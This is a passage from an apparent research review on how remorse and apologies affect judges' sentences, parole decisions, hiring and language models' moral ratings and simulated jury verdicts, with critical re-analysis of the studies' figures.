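| Street robbery | 241 | Prison sentence | 33.4 months | 31.7 months |

Only the differences for speeding, the threat and the robbery were statistically significant.

In the handsaw case, the manufacturer's chief executive told a man who had lost fingers that he was terribly sorry and accepted full responsibility. Judges who read this apology suggested, if anything, a higher settlement. The admission of fault should not have raised the figure, because the company had already conceded liability. Lawyers who read the same case expected the apology to lower the judge's figure. Their average guess was about $362,000 without it and $296,000 with it, though that difference could also be due to chance.

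In the barbecue case, some judges read that the defendant was drunk and careless, and others read that he pulled the chair away as a prank. The median settlement was $100,000 with or without an apology. Comparing the two versions could have shown whether judges, like the lay participants in earlier studies, give less credit for an apology after a deliberate wrong. But the article's text and table contradict each other about which kind of defendant the apology helped, and none of the differences was significant.

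The debtor in the third case, Jared, went on holiday to Cancun knowing he would lose his new job for it, charged $2,976 to a new credit card, and then asked the court to cancel the debt. His apology had no significant effect on bankruptcy judges, but it was weak. He called his spending reckless and wrong, then said he could not repay it. In a study by Robbennolt and Lawless with a fuller apology, 41% of bankruptcy judges approved a couple's repayment plan when the couple apologized, against 34% when they did not. That difference was not significant either.

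An apology clearly did harm only in the speeding case. Debbie drove at 52 miles per hour in a 35 zone. When she told the judge that she was very sorry, entirely to blame and wouldn't do it again, her average fine was 42% higher. Rachlinski and colleagues suspect that the judges thought she was insincere, which is plausible, though the fines alone can't show it. Apologies may work better at the roadside. Zhong describes a survey of more than 1,000 American and Canadian drivers in which expressing remorse to the police was associated with a ticket about $34 cheaper. But the drivers were recalling their own stops, and those who apologised may have been politer in other ways.

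The researchers made the victim in the death-threat case a judge who was a friend and colleague of the judges reading it, so that an apology would be as likely as possible to affect the sentence. The defendant had lost a lawsuit and sent the victim a photograph of the victim's family with a threat written on it. An apology took nearly five months off an average sentence of almost two years. The 34 federal judges in the sample gave slightly longer sentences after an apology (1.52 years against 1.33 without one), but that group is too small to prove much.

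In the more ordinary robbery case, a man grabbed a woman's purse and she was hurt when she fell. Minnesota's guidelines recommended 33 months, and most judges chose that sentence. When he apologized, 23% went lower, compared with 12% when he said nothing. Some judges also read a statement in which the victim demanded an apology, but the demand made no difference to the average sentence.

The apology reduced the judges' sentences by about 20% in the threat case and 5% in the robbery case. Lay people in a study by Robinson and others reduced hypothetical sentences by 30% to 61%. The comparison isn't quite fair to the judges, because the lay participants set a punishment first and then learned that the offender had apologised and was truly remorseful. A judge can never know whether an offender's remorse is real.

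Two things other than the criminal setting could explain why apologies helped in the two prison cases but not elsewhere. The apologies in those cases were the most complete, with an explanation and a promise as well as regret and acceptance of responsibility. In both cases, the defendant who didn't apologise had also turned down a chance to speak, so some of the gap may be a penalty for silence.

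Shostak and Guffey adapted the speeding experiment to a Missouri littering case, in which a woman threw a fast-food bag onto the grass in a park. They mailed the case to judges and commissioners in three jurisdictions and got 38 replies. Their list of fines doesn't support their conclusion that the apology hurt her. The average fine was lower after an apology in St. Louis City ($50 against $75) and St. Charles County ($58 against $100), and higher only in St. Louis County ($60 against $50). The article's text reverses the St. Charles result. Across all 38 replies, the average fine was $54 with an apology and $67 without, and the median was $50 in both groups. Three fines of $150 or more account for the difference in averages, so the experiment is too small to show whether the apology affected the fines.

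### Reading remorse from a face

Rachlinski and colleagues also describe the sentencing of Edward Oberwise, who was convicted of sexual misconduct with minors. Oberwise told the court how sorry he was. The judge replied that Oberwise was sorry he had been caught, and listed what he should have said, including that he was ashamed and would never forgive himself. The judge may have been right about Oberwise, but another defendant might say those things only because he had a better lawyer.

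In *So You're Sorry?* (2014), Zhong, Baranoski and colleagues interviewed 23 criminal judges in Connecticut about how they recognise remorse. The judges often read the same behaviour in opposite ways, so they can't all have been reading it correctly. Some took eye contact as a sign of remorse, while others took a lack of eye contact as a sign of it. Some thought a lowered head showed respect, and others an absence of remorse. One judge ordered young offenders to write letters of apology, while another said he would never order anyone to write one. They also disagreed about whether remorse can be read at all. One claimed to be "in the credibility business", and another thought it "the height of arrogance" for judges to believe they could tell. The sample is small, comes from one state and relied on judges recommending other judges, so it can't show how common each view is.

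Children's demeanour is especially hard to interpret. Zhong summarises seven cases, collected by the law professor Martha Duncan, of children aged nine to seventeen who had committed serious crimes. Police, psychologists and judges took laughter, a blank face or sound sleep after a killing as a sign that a child felt no remorse. Duncan points out that joking and denial are common ways of coping, and that sleep can be an escape.

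Observers' existing opinions of a defendant also affect how remorseful he seems to them. In the Capital Jury Project, researchers interviewed former jurors from death penalty cases. Jurors saw less remorse in defendants they thought dangerous and more in those they thought had loved their families. In South Carolina, almost 40% of jurors were more likely to vote for death when a defendant showed no remorse. A prior impression of a defendant's character can therefore influence whether he is sentenced to death by changing how remorseful he seems, even though his remorse looks like a separate fact.

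In *The Double-Edged Sword of Remorse and Emotions in Research on Criminal-Legal Decision-makers*, Greberman and Berryessa (2025) describe something similar among 151 probation officers, whose reports recommend sentences to judges. The officers doubted expressions of remorse from defendants with certain "signals" of violence. Some of these signals reflected conduct, such as a long criminal record, but they also included being male or coming from a particular culture. Some officers also struggled to read the emotions of gang members, whose lives were very different from their own. These interviews suggest how bias could enter judgments of remorse, but they don't measure how much race or culture alone changes those judgments.

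Some officers worried that a psychiatric diagnosis might stop a defendant from showing remorse in the usual way, while others became more suspicious of any remorse he showed. The Connecticut judges mostly made allowances for mental illness, but Zhong and colleagues found that they tended to treat a defendant as either mentally ill or not, with little attention to the kind of illness or its severity. A defendant with an undiagnosed illness would get no allowance.

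English sentencing guidance has gradually added warnings that an offender's demeanour can mislead courts about remorse. The Sentencing Council's *M3 Remorse* (2019) gave nerves, immaturity and an expectation of discrimination as possible reasons. The Council's *Aggravating and mitigating factors in sentencing guidelines and their expanded explanations* records a recommendation to add learning disability, communication difficulties and cultural differences. The version of the guidance in force since April 2024 includes mental disorder and learning disabilities.

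### Looking at conduct instead

One reply is that courts should judge remorse by what defendants do. Several Connecticut judges said they looked at whether a defendant had made restitution, started treatment or obeyed court orders. The federal commentary on acceptance of responsibility, reproduced in Justia's *Acceptance of Responsibility*, similarly lists giving up crime, surrendering voluntarily and paying restitution before a finding of guilt.

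Conduct can also contradict an apology. In a case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (2025), a woman pleaded guilty and agreed that she owed over two million dollars in restitution, then bought an expensive new SUV less than a week later. The court held that the purchase was inconsistent with accepting responsibility to repay her victims. In *United States v. Luis Mercado*, the probation office acknowledged that the defendant had expressed remorse but advised against the sentencing reduction for accepting responsibility, because he had used cocaine and failed to complete drug treatment after pleading guilty. *Mercado* is weaker evidence about remorse, since an addict can be sorry for a crime and still relapse.

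Conduct can be an ambiguous sign of remorse too. One Connecticut judge said that paying one's way out of trouble isn't necessarily remorse, and a guilty plea may simply be a good bargain. The judges disagreed about the Alford plea, in which a defendant accepts conviction without admitting to the crime. Some called it tactical and neutral, while others called it "the opposite of remorse". Few of those who held it against defendants seemed to consider that a lawyer might have recommended it.

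Even so, an early confession or unprompted repayment is harder to fake than a speech at sentencing. But even real remorse may not make reoffending less likely. Zhong cites two legal scholars, Bagaric and Amarasekara, who argue there is no evidence that remorseful offenders reoffend less.

### Scoring remorse in parole hearings

*On the role of parole candidates' language in parole board hearings* (Büschken, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to measure remorse on a much larger scale. Software transcribed recordings of 1,659 hearings held in Kentucky and Nevada between 2017 and 2021, and two assistants corrected the transcripts. Hearings lasted 12 minutes on average, and boards granted parole in 52% of them.

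OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received everything the candidate said, wrote a short summary and then scored the candidate's remorse on a 10-point scale. With separate prompts, the researchers also had it score:

- asking for forgiveness;
- self-serving regret, such as regret over time lost in prison;
- evasive language;
- distancing, in which the candidate blames others or denies any part in the crime;
- how fluent, grammatical and coherent the candidate was.

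To check the scores, five research assistants read 40 transcripts, half of which the model had rated high on remorse and half low. Their majority verdict matched the model's on 39 of the 40 for remorse and on 34 of 38 for evasiveness. These results suggest that the model can tell high remorse from low, but the check didn't test whether a transcript scored 7 shows more remorse than one scored 6.

The researchers then estimated how each score related to the board's decision, holding constant the candidate's age, sex, race, type of crime and official risk assessment, the length of the hearing, and the other language scores.

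| One point more on | Change in the chance of parole (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Coherence | +4.7 |
| Remorse | +3.7 |
| Self-serving regret | +3.0 |
| Asking for forgiveness | −1.5 (not significant) |
| Evasive language | −1.7 |
| Distancing | −1.8 |

With other factors held at their averages, the estimated chance of parole rose from about 40% at the bottom of the ten-point remorse scale to over 80% at the top. Coherence mattered at least as much, which supports the worry that inarticulate people get less credit for the remorse they feel. An earlier study of 754 California hearings, in which people coded remorse as present or absent, found no significant effect. The ten-point scale may pick up differences that a yes-or-no code misses. Boards in different states may also behave differently, since the link between remorse and parole was much stronger in Kentucky than in Nevada.

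The most surprising result is that self-serving regret went with a better chance of release, since the researchers had included it as a sign that a candidate had not changed. Perhaps a candidate who talks about the years he has missed with his children also gives the board a reason to think he will stay out of prison. In battery and murder cases, self-serving regret went with a lower chance of release, but the paper gives no margins of error for those smaller groups.

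These results don't show that remorseful words cause boards to grant parole. A board already inclined to release someone may ask questions that give him more chances to sound remorseful. The scores could also carry the model's own biases. Black candidates were about 7 percentage points less likely than white candidates to get parole, but the gap fell to about 5 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers added the language scores to their analysis. Boards might have been responding to real differences in what candidates said, or the model's scores and the boards' decisions might both have been biased against the same ways of speaking. The study also did not follow anyone after release, so it can't show whether the boards were right to reward remorse.

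### Punishment already served

Courts subtract punishment already served from the sentence. A defendant who spends 100 days in jail awaiting trial and then receives a one-year sentence generally has 265 days left, unless the 100 days have already counted towards another sentence.

Büschken and colleagues list two earlier studies in which prisoners who had served more time were more likely to get parole. But those prisoners may also have been older and nearer the end of their sentences, so the pattern doesn't show that parole boards give credit for the punishment itself.

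Employers are concerned instead with whether they can trust an applicant. For *The Mark of a Criminal Record* (2003), Devah Pager sent pairs of young men to apply for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. One man in each pair claimed to have a drug conviction and to have served 18 months in prison, and the two took turns in that role. Employers called back 34% of white applicants without a record and 17% of those with one. For Black applicants, the figures were 14% and 5%. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City. Among employers who asked about criminal records, applicants without one got 63% more callbacks.

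So an applicant who has served his sentence is still worse off than he would have been without the conviction. But these audits don't measure how much credit employers give for served punishment, because they compare a man who committed a crime and served his time with a man who did neither. Measuring that would take two applicants with the same conviction, only one of whom had completed the sentence.

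Researchers can test the effect of a certificate of rehabilitation by adding one to an otherwise identical record. Peter Leasure and Tia Stevens Andersen (2016) did this in Ohio, where courts can issue a certificate of qualification for employment to people with convictions. About 10% of their fictional applicants with a drug conviction got a positive response, compared with about 25% of those who also had a certificate and 29% of those with no record. The certificate closed most of the gap, but it may not have done so by making applicants seem more trustworthy, since it also gives employers some legal protection if they are sued for negligent hiring.

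## Rating experiments: how models score acts described with remorse

Judges and parole boards see remorse along with everything else about a defendant, but a researcher can show a model the same case with and without remorse and compare its ratings. Saim and Jiang (2026) did this for twelve emotions, including remorse, in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*

### Twelve emotions and seven models

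Most of their cases started as posts on "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A dataset called Social-Chem-101 contains a phrase summarizing each post, such as buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter, and an estimate, from 0 to 4, of how widely people would agree with the act. The main analysis uses the 4,678 situations that scored below 3, which Saim and Jiang call contested.

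For each situation, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then picked one positive emotion (compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride or relief) and one negative emotion (anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse or sadness). It added each emotion to the situation using one of four templates: "Feeling remorse, …", "Out of remorse, …", "In my remorse, …" or an adverb such as "angrily". The added text gave no reason for the feeling. The puppy case became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy…" in one version and "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy…" in the other.

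Seven models rated the original and both new versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The first three columns of figures below come from the paper and show the average change from the original rating. The last column is an estimate.

| Model | Positive emotions | Negative emotions | Negative emotions except remorse | Remorse alone (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | −1.46 | +0.4 |
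| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | −0.98 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | −0.04 | +0.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | −0.38 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | −0.68 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | −0.47 | +0.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.37 | +0.8 |

In general, positive emotions made an act more acceptable and negative emotions made it less so, with the largest shifts in small models. Remorse was the main exception. Saim and Jiang report that it substantially raised acceptability, and the table shows that the average for negative emotions drops in every model when they leave remorse out.

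The estimates assume that each of the six negative emotions appeared equally often. The overall average is then one-sixth remorse and five-sixths everything else, which gives

$$\text{remorse} = 6 \times \text{all negative} - 5 \times \text{negative except remorse}$$

For GPT-5.1 that is 6 × (−0.24) − 5 × (−0.47), or about +0.9. The paper says the emotions were used uniformly, but GPT-5.1 also had to pick emotions that suited each situation, so remorse may have appeared more often than one time in six. If remorse made up a quarter of the negative versions, the estimate for GPT-5.1 would fall to about +0.45, and the one for Qwen-3-8B would be slightly below zero. For situations where people mostly agree about the act, the paper gives remorse figures of +1.79 for Qwen-3-30B and +0.76 for Llama-3.3-70B. The size of the estimates is therefore believable, though the one for Qwen-3-30B is probably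 too high.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash both seem to have given higher ratings when remorse was added and lower ratings when other negative emotions were added. These shifts partly offset each other, so the average shifts are small, and Saim and Jiang therefore describe both models as nearly immune to added emotion. GPT-5.1 may well respond to remorse by half a point or more on a seven-point scale, but a developer who read only the averages would conclude that it barely responds to a wrongdoer's feelings.

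Relief is a pleasant emotion, but it tended to lower the ratings, while remorse tended to raise them. Gemini-3-Flash lowered its ratings by 0.44 points for relief in the situations where people mostly agree, and by 0.38 for pride. Saim and Jiang suggest that relief implies earlier wrongdoing, so a model infers that the narrator knew she was doing something wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because remorse implies the same knowledge and has the opposite effect. A simpler explanation is that a narrator who feels relief may be glad to have got away with the wrong, while one who feels remorse minds having done it.

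### Claims to deserve something

Saim and Jiang ran the same test on 1,008 claims of entitlement from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions with agreed answers. The claims come in groups of four that differ by a few words. In one group, a woman says she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it's their anniversary, because it's her birthday, because his brother died, or because she cheated on him. Only the first two claims are reasonable. Saim and Jiang added the same emotions to all four claims in each group.

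A model should rate the reasonable claims higher, on average, than the unreasonable ones. Adding a negative emotion changed which pair of claims scored higher in 20% of the groups for Llama-3.1-8B, 19% for Qwen-3-8B, 4% for Gemini-3-Flash and 3% for GPT-5.1. The paper's headline claim that emotions can reverse a model's moral judgments is based on the 20% figure, which combines all the negative emotions. A reversal doesn't necessarily mean that a judgment changed from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". Some groups would probably also reverse if a model rated the unchanged claims twice, particularly where the original scores were close.

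Remorse raised ratings of these claims much less than it raised ratings of acts. Most models' ratings of the unreasonable claims stayed level or fell slightly; the exception was GPT-OSS-20B, whose ratings rose by 1.70 points. Remorse lowered ratings of the reasonable claims less than any other negative emotion did, and two models rated them slightly higher (GPT-5.1 by 0.15 and GPT-OSS-20B by 0.53). By comparison, anger lowered Qwen-3-30B's ratings by about two points.

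The difference makes some sense, because a woman who feels remorse and still insists that she deserves dinner because she cheated is contradicting herself, much like the player who apologised while making an unfair offer. An act described in half a sentence contains no such contradiction, or a much less obvious one.

### Remorse during the act

In "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy", the speaker feels remorse but buys the puppy anyway, and she has not apologised or promised to behave differently. The scale also rates the act, not the person, so the experiment does not directly measure how much credit a wrongdoer gets for remorse.

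Feeling remorse during an act could reasonably make the act look better or worse. Suppose the employee with the taxi receipts had written, "Feeling remorse, I am claiming for a ride I never took." She knows the claim is wrong and files it anyway, which seems worse than filing it by mistake. But a reader might also guess that somebody who hates what she is doing has a pressing reason for it, such as overdue rent. Neither reading is obviously wrong. Saim and Jiang offer an explanation like the second, that models take remorse as a sign of moral awareness or extenuating circumstances.

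The template "Out of remorse" raises a different problem because it makes remorse the motive. Someone who gives her former husband their car out of remorse is making amends for something she did earlier. Because this resembles restitution, a model has good reason to rate it higher than the same gift without a stated motive. The results for each emotion combine all four templates, so we can't tell how much of the rise in ratings comes from cases like this.

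The way the experiment presented the cases may also have enlarged the effect. Each prompt contained the original, positive and negative versions together, and told the model to consider how much the added emotions changed the act's acceptability. The model then wrote a sentence comparing each new version with the original. The nine-country survey of people had a similar weakness. Putting "Feeling relief" beside "Feeling remorse" may lead a model to rate one lower and the other higher because of the contrast. If GPT-5.1 often paired those two emotions, the two exceptions could partly be one effect counted twice.

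GPT-5.1's choice of emotions could also affect the results. It presumably chose remorse for acts that people tend to regret, which may have had low ratings to begin with. An act that starts at 2 can rise by five points but fall by only one. Assigning the emotions at random would remove this problem but produce some very odd sentences.

The models may also have been partly rating the feeling instead of the act. Remorse fits a questionable act, while pride and relief do not. Remorse is a poor fit for a claim to deserve something, which would explain why it had less effect in the ETHICS cases. Models can judge whether an emotion is appropriate. *Feeling Rules in Language Models* (2026) tested this with 1,320 vignettes covering 12 roles in 6 institutional settings, and the six model families differed widely in how readily they disapproved of an emotion. Some that looked equally lenient when asked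 directly differed in the probabilities they gave to different answers. If a rating of the act also includes a rating of the feeling, a model could give a remorseful fraudster a higher score even if it judged the fraud itself to be just as wrong.

A control, such as a version with an added phrase that is emotional but irrelevant to the wrong, would help separate these possibilities. Such a phrase is hard to write. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) uses similar material and acknowledges as a limitation that what counts as morally irrelevant is highly subjective.

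### Four human raters

Saim and Jiang conclude that the systematic shifts they found in models do not occur in people, and they call this difference an alignment gap. They base the conclusion on ratings from four annotators, who each scored all three versions of 100 randomly chosen situations.

| Annotator | Original | Change with positive emotion | Change with negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
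| 1 | 3.79 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 3.55 | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| 3 | 4.07 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 3.87 | +0.08 | +0.85 |
| Average | 3.82 | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Negative emotions raised the four annotators' average rating by a quarter of a point but lowered the average in five of the seven models. Most of the human increase came from the fourth annotator, and without that annotator it would be about 0.04. If we treat the four as a sample of people in general, the standard error of the average is about 0.23, so these figures are consistent with a real rise, no change or even a small fall.

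The gap also varies by model. The annotators' own shifts for negative emotions run from −0.26 to +0.85, and GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3-30B fall inside that range. Qwen-3-8B, whose ratings fall by more than a point on average, is clearly outside it, and the two Llama models are outside by less. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that certain open models over-react to unpleasant emotions, but little that the better-performing models do.

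Remorse shifted the models' and the human annotators' ratings in the same direction. Saim and Jiang report in an appendix that it raised the ratings of all four annotators, and they accept that the pattern may reflect a real association in human moral psychology. The abstract lists remorse as a paradox in the models' behaviour but doesn't mention that the human raters shared it. Anger fits the claimed gap between models and humans better, since it consistently lowered the models' ratings while the annotators' shifts ranged from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.6.

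There may be too few ratings to show whether models and people respond to remorse by the same amount. If remorse made up a sixth of the negative versions, each annotator rated only about 17 remorseful acts.

### Emotions the models missed

An earlier comparison of models with people seems to point the other way. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models the full text of 10,826 posts from the same Reddit forum. Each model chose one of the forum's five verdicts (the narrator is at fault, the other person is, both are, neither is, or there is too little information) and explained its choice in a paragraph. The human verdict for each post was the one in the comment with the most net votes.

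Saim and Jiang cite this work as showing that models overlook emotional cues that people rely on, and contrast it with their own finding that models over-respond to emotion. The evidence that models overlook these cues is weaker than their citation suggests. Part of it is a single post in which a narrator's 18-year-old sister asks for help buying Plan B, an emergency contraceptive pill. The sister has social anxiety, and the shop keeps the pills locked up, so she would have to ask a stranger for one. The narrator refuses to help, thinking that she should learn to cope. The top Reddit comment angrily said that this was no time for a lesson in confidence. Most of the models weighed support for the sister against her need to grow, without considering what the pill implied about her situation. Sachdeva and van Nuenen say that researchers still need to examine how far the observation holds elsewhere.

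All seven models mentioned the sister's anxiety, which the post states outright, but they missed her urgency and probable fear, which a reader has to infer from the pill. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B reached the same verdict as the top commenter, on the grounds that the narrator lacked empathy.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also trained classifiers to detect six moral themes in the explanations across the whole dataset. Reddit users invoked the theme of feelings more often than the models did. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Haiku and Reddit users were all less likely to clear the narrator when they invoked it, by nearly 30% in Claude Haiku's case. Explanations probably discuss feelings most when the narrator has hurt somebody's, so this pattern doesn't show that mentioning feelings caused the blame.

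Both results can be true because the two studies tested different abilities. Saim and Jiang named the emotion in the first few words of a short sentence and told the model to consider it. In a Reddit post, the emotion may belong to any of several people, may never be named, and appears among several hundred words of other detail. A model could easily respond too strongly to the word "remorse" and still miss remorse that nobody names. The seven models in the Reddit comparison are also much older, and newer models may be better at inferring unstated emotions.

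A model that gives credit for stated remorse but doesn't reliably infer it from behavior would put inarticulate wrongdoers at a disadvantage, as courts seem to. It would judge an employee more leniently if she wrote that she was full of remorse, but it might miss the remorse of one who quietly paid the money back and stopped sleeping. Nobody has tested this prediction directly.

### Admitting fault in a dispute

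In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, the same two researchers (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) later came closer to testing remorse on full-length posts. They had a model make small additions to 2,939 newer posts. Three additions were meant to turn the verdict against the narrator. One expressed self-doubt ("I feel like I messed up here"), one reported that other people thought the narrator had overreacted, and one admitted to having reacted this way before. Three others were meant to help the narrator, including "I don't think I did anything wrong here."

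Together, the self-critical additions moved verdicts towards blaming the narrator. Reporting other people's disapproval had the largest effect, a shift of 4.3 percentage points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva think that models treat self-criticism as honest disclosure and adjust the blame accordingly. That seems reasonable for the second and third additions, which give new evidence against the narrator. But the first gives only her opinion of herself, and the combined result doesn't show how much that opinion alone affected the verdicts.

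This seems to conflict with the finding that remorse makes an act more acceptable. In court, it matters a great deal whether remorse comes before or after the verdict, and the same distinction may explain the difference here. A Reddit post describes a dispute in which fault is still undecided, so "I messed up" is a partial confession of fault. In the puppy case, the narrator clearly bought the puppy, so her remorse adds no evidence that she did it and can only soften the judgment.

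Denying fault did not help either. The line "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points. In one post, a man whose girlfriend gets anxious from caffeine asks whether she is sure she wants caffeinated tea, and she feels judged. Three of the four models originally said nobody was at fault. When the denial replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong, three of the four blamed him. The question had signaled slight doubt, so the models may have been reacting to its removal as much as to the denial.

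Of the additions meant to help the narrator, the most effective accused the other person of having done this kind of thing before. Self-serving apologies often contain both a denial and an accusation. These results suggest that a model might penalise "I did nothing wrong" while giving some credit for "he does it too", although neither line appeared as part of an apology.

All of these effects are small compared with the models' ordinary inconsistency. The six additions changed 10.8% of verdicts on average, but 8.3% of verdicts changed when the models judged the same text again. The additions changed verdicts clearly more often than repetition did for GPT-4.1 (12.1% against 3.9%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (10.7% against 6.2%). The two rates were about equal for Qwen2.5-72B, and the additions changed fewer verdicts than repetition did for DeepSeek V3. Retelling a post in the third person changed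 27.3% of verdicts, so any credit models give a wrongdoer when judging her own account may not carry over to a case file about her.

### Apologies after the wrong

No wrongdoer in these experiments apologizes to the victim or returns any money. Researchers have tested several forms of the employee's letter and her silent bank transfer on people, but there appears to be no published study that adds either an apology or repayment to a written case and asks a model to rate the wrongdoer again. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examines apologies with and without compensation, but in a game between model agents, where the outcome is whether they cooperate afterwards.

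## Simulated juries, sentencing and hiring decisions by models

Courtroom simulations come closer to this test. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 language models judge 500 invented criminal cases as jurors, with and without a statement from the defendant. Some statements apologise for the harm, so the comparison resembles adding the employee's letter to her file. But the statements also argue against conviction.

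### Five hundred contested cases

The cases form a benchmark called JuryBench. GPT-5.4 wrote them in response to a prompt for controversial cases in which conviction was slightly more likely than acquittal. In one, a woman fatally stabs her partner during a late-night fight. Her fingerprints are on the kitchen knife, he appears to have sent her threats, and no camera recorded what happened.

GPT-5.4 invented two defendants for each case, one who fits a common stereotype and one who goes against it, and gave each a statement of about 15 sentences. The woman in the stabbing case says she is devastated and sorry beyond words, but also that she feared for her child, that the victim came at her with a bottle, and that she never planned to kill him. A practising lawyer spent two weeks checking the cases and statements for realism and flagged 67 cases for rewriting.

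The jurors were twelve profiles, also generated by GPT-5.4, spread evenly from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each model played all twelve. In every case, it chose one verdict from a list of possible charges and "not guilty", then explained its choice in about 50 words. If the explanation conflicted with the verdict, the model had to decide again.

To compare verdicts, the lawyer gave every charge a severity from 0, for an acquittal, to 15, for the gravest crimes. Anything above 5 is a felony. For each defendant and juror, Wu then calculates

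$$\text{statement effect} = \text{severity without the statement} - \text{severity with it}$$

A positive effect means the statement made the verdict more lenient. If a juror convicts on a charge of severity 9 without the statement and severity 6 with it, the effect is +3.

The paper reports 432,000 decisions, but its design implies 480,000. It has 500 cases, and twenty models, twelve jurors, two defendants and two conditions give 960 verdicts per case, a figure the paper also uses. Eighteen models would give exactly 432,000, so the total may date from before Wu added the last two models, though the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

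### Most verdicts stayed the same

The last column of the table covers 25 cases that Wu also gave to human participants.

| Model | Statement effect, 500 cases | Verdicts made lighter | Verdicts made heavier | Statement effect, 25 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.55 | 15% | 5% | +0.50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | +0.33 | 14% | 9% | +0.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | +0.31 | 19% | 12% | −0.31 |
| Llama 4 | +0.09 | 15% | 13% | +0.04 |
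| GPT-5.4 Mini | +0.05 | 12% | 11% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.05 | 7% | 7% | −0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.06 | 8% | 9% | −0.11 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | −0.09 | 14% | 14% | −0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 9% | 9% | −0.65 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.14 | 16% | 16% | −0.28 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −0.20 | 6% | 8% | −0.17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −0.21 | 15% | 16% | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −0.23 | 12% | 14% | −0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.24 | 8% | 12% | −0.56 |
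| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.25 | 12% | 14% | −0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.28 | 12% | 14% | −0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.30 | 11% | 14% | −0.51 |
| GLM 5 | −0.38 | 12% | 17% | −0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 8% | 14% | −0.87 |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11% | 19% | −0.92 |

Over the 500 cases, the statements made verdicts more lenient on average in 5 models and harsher in 15. The mean change across all 20 models was about −0.11, which is tiny on a 15-point scale. Depending on the model, between 68% and 86% of verdicts didn't change. Those that did could change a lot, since an acquittal and any felony are more than five points apart.

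Wu compares the unchanged verdicts to research suggesting that most human jurors make up their minds early in a trial and stick to their first impression. The comparison is loose because the models judged the case with the statement and the case without it separately, so they had no first impression to revise.

Some of the changes are probably noise, like the 8% of Reddit verdicts that changed when models judged the same post again. Wu ran most models on a setting that reduces randomness but doesn't report how often a verdict changes on a second run. Random changes should make verdicts lighter about as often as heavier, so they can't easily explain the results for Gemini 3 Flash (15% against 5%) or Qwen3 (11% against 19%). They could explain much of the change in GPT-5.5's verdicts, where both figures are 9%.

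In the version with a statement, Wu also told jurors to "especially consider" the speech and added that it might influence credibility, remorse and perceived intent. Wu removed those instructions from the other version, so the statement effect combines what the defendant said with an instruction to take it seriously.

Whether a model becomes more lenient or harsher can depend on which cases a researcher picks. Over the full set, Grok-4.3 became more lenient and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no effect, but in the 25 cases both became harsher, Gemini 3.1 Pro by more than half a point. This evidence doesn't justify calling Grok lenient or Gemini 3.1 Pro neutral.

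### Separating remorse from the rest of the statement

When a statement argues self-defence, describes a frightened child and apologises, any of the three could change the verdict. In one case, a Gemini 3 Flash juror moves from guilty to not guilty after a woman charged with concealing a murder weapon explains that she was protecting her family from retaliation. Her justification changed the verdict, and remorse may have played no part.

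To separate these influences, the lawyer rated each statement from 1 to 5 for emotional appeal ($p$) and again for remorse ($q$). A remorse rating of 1 meant little or none, and 5 meant strong remorse with accountability and moral reflection. Wu also measured how well each juror matched each defendant ($M$). Every defendant has a score from −5 to +5 for whether conservatives or liberals would feel closer to someone with that background, and $M$ is that score times the juror's own ideology score. A defendant at +4 and a juror at +3 give a match of +12, while the same defendant and a juror at −3 give −12. Wu then fitted this equation for each model:

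$$\text{statement effect} = \alpha + \beta_1 z(p) + \beta_2 z(q) + \beta_3 z(M)$$

Here $z$ expresses each of the three measures in standard deviations from its average, so that they share a common scale. The remorse coefficient, $\beta_2$, estimates how much more lenient the verdict becomes when a statement is one standard deviation more remorseful but equal in emotional appeal and match.

More remorse was associated with less severe verdicts in what Wu calls a sizable minority of models, including DeepSeek V4, Gemini and some GPT models, and with harsher verdicts in Grok and a few other GPT models. It made no clear difference in about half of the 20 models. The juror's similarity to the defendant had a more consistent effect than remorse did. It was associated with leniency in most models and with significantly harsher verdicts in none.

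These coefficients are less reliable than their significance tests suggest. They depend on one lawyer's ratings, and the paper doesn't report a second rater. Each model's equation uses about 12,000 pairs of defendant and juror, but these come from only 1,000 statements, each judged by twelve jurors whose verdicts tend to be similar. Treating those verdicts as independent makes chance results look significant too often, and the paper mentions no correction for this.

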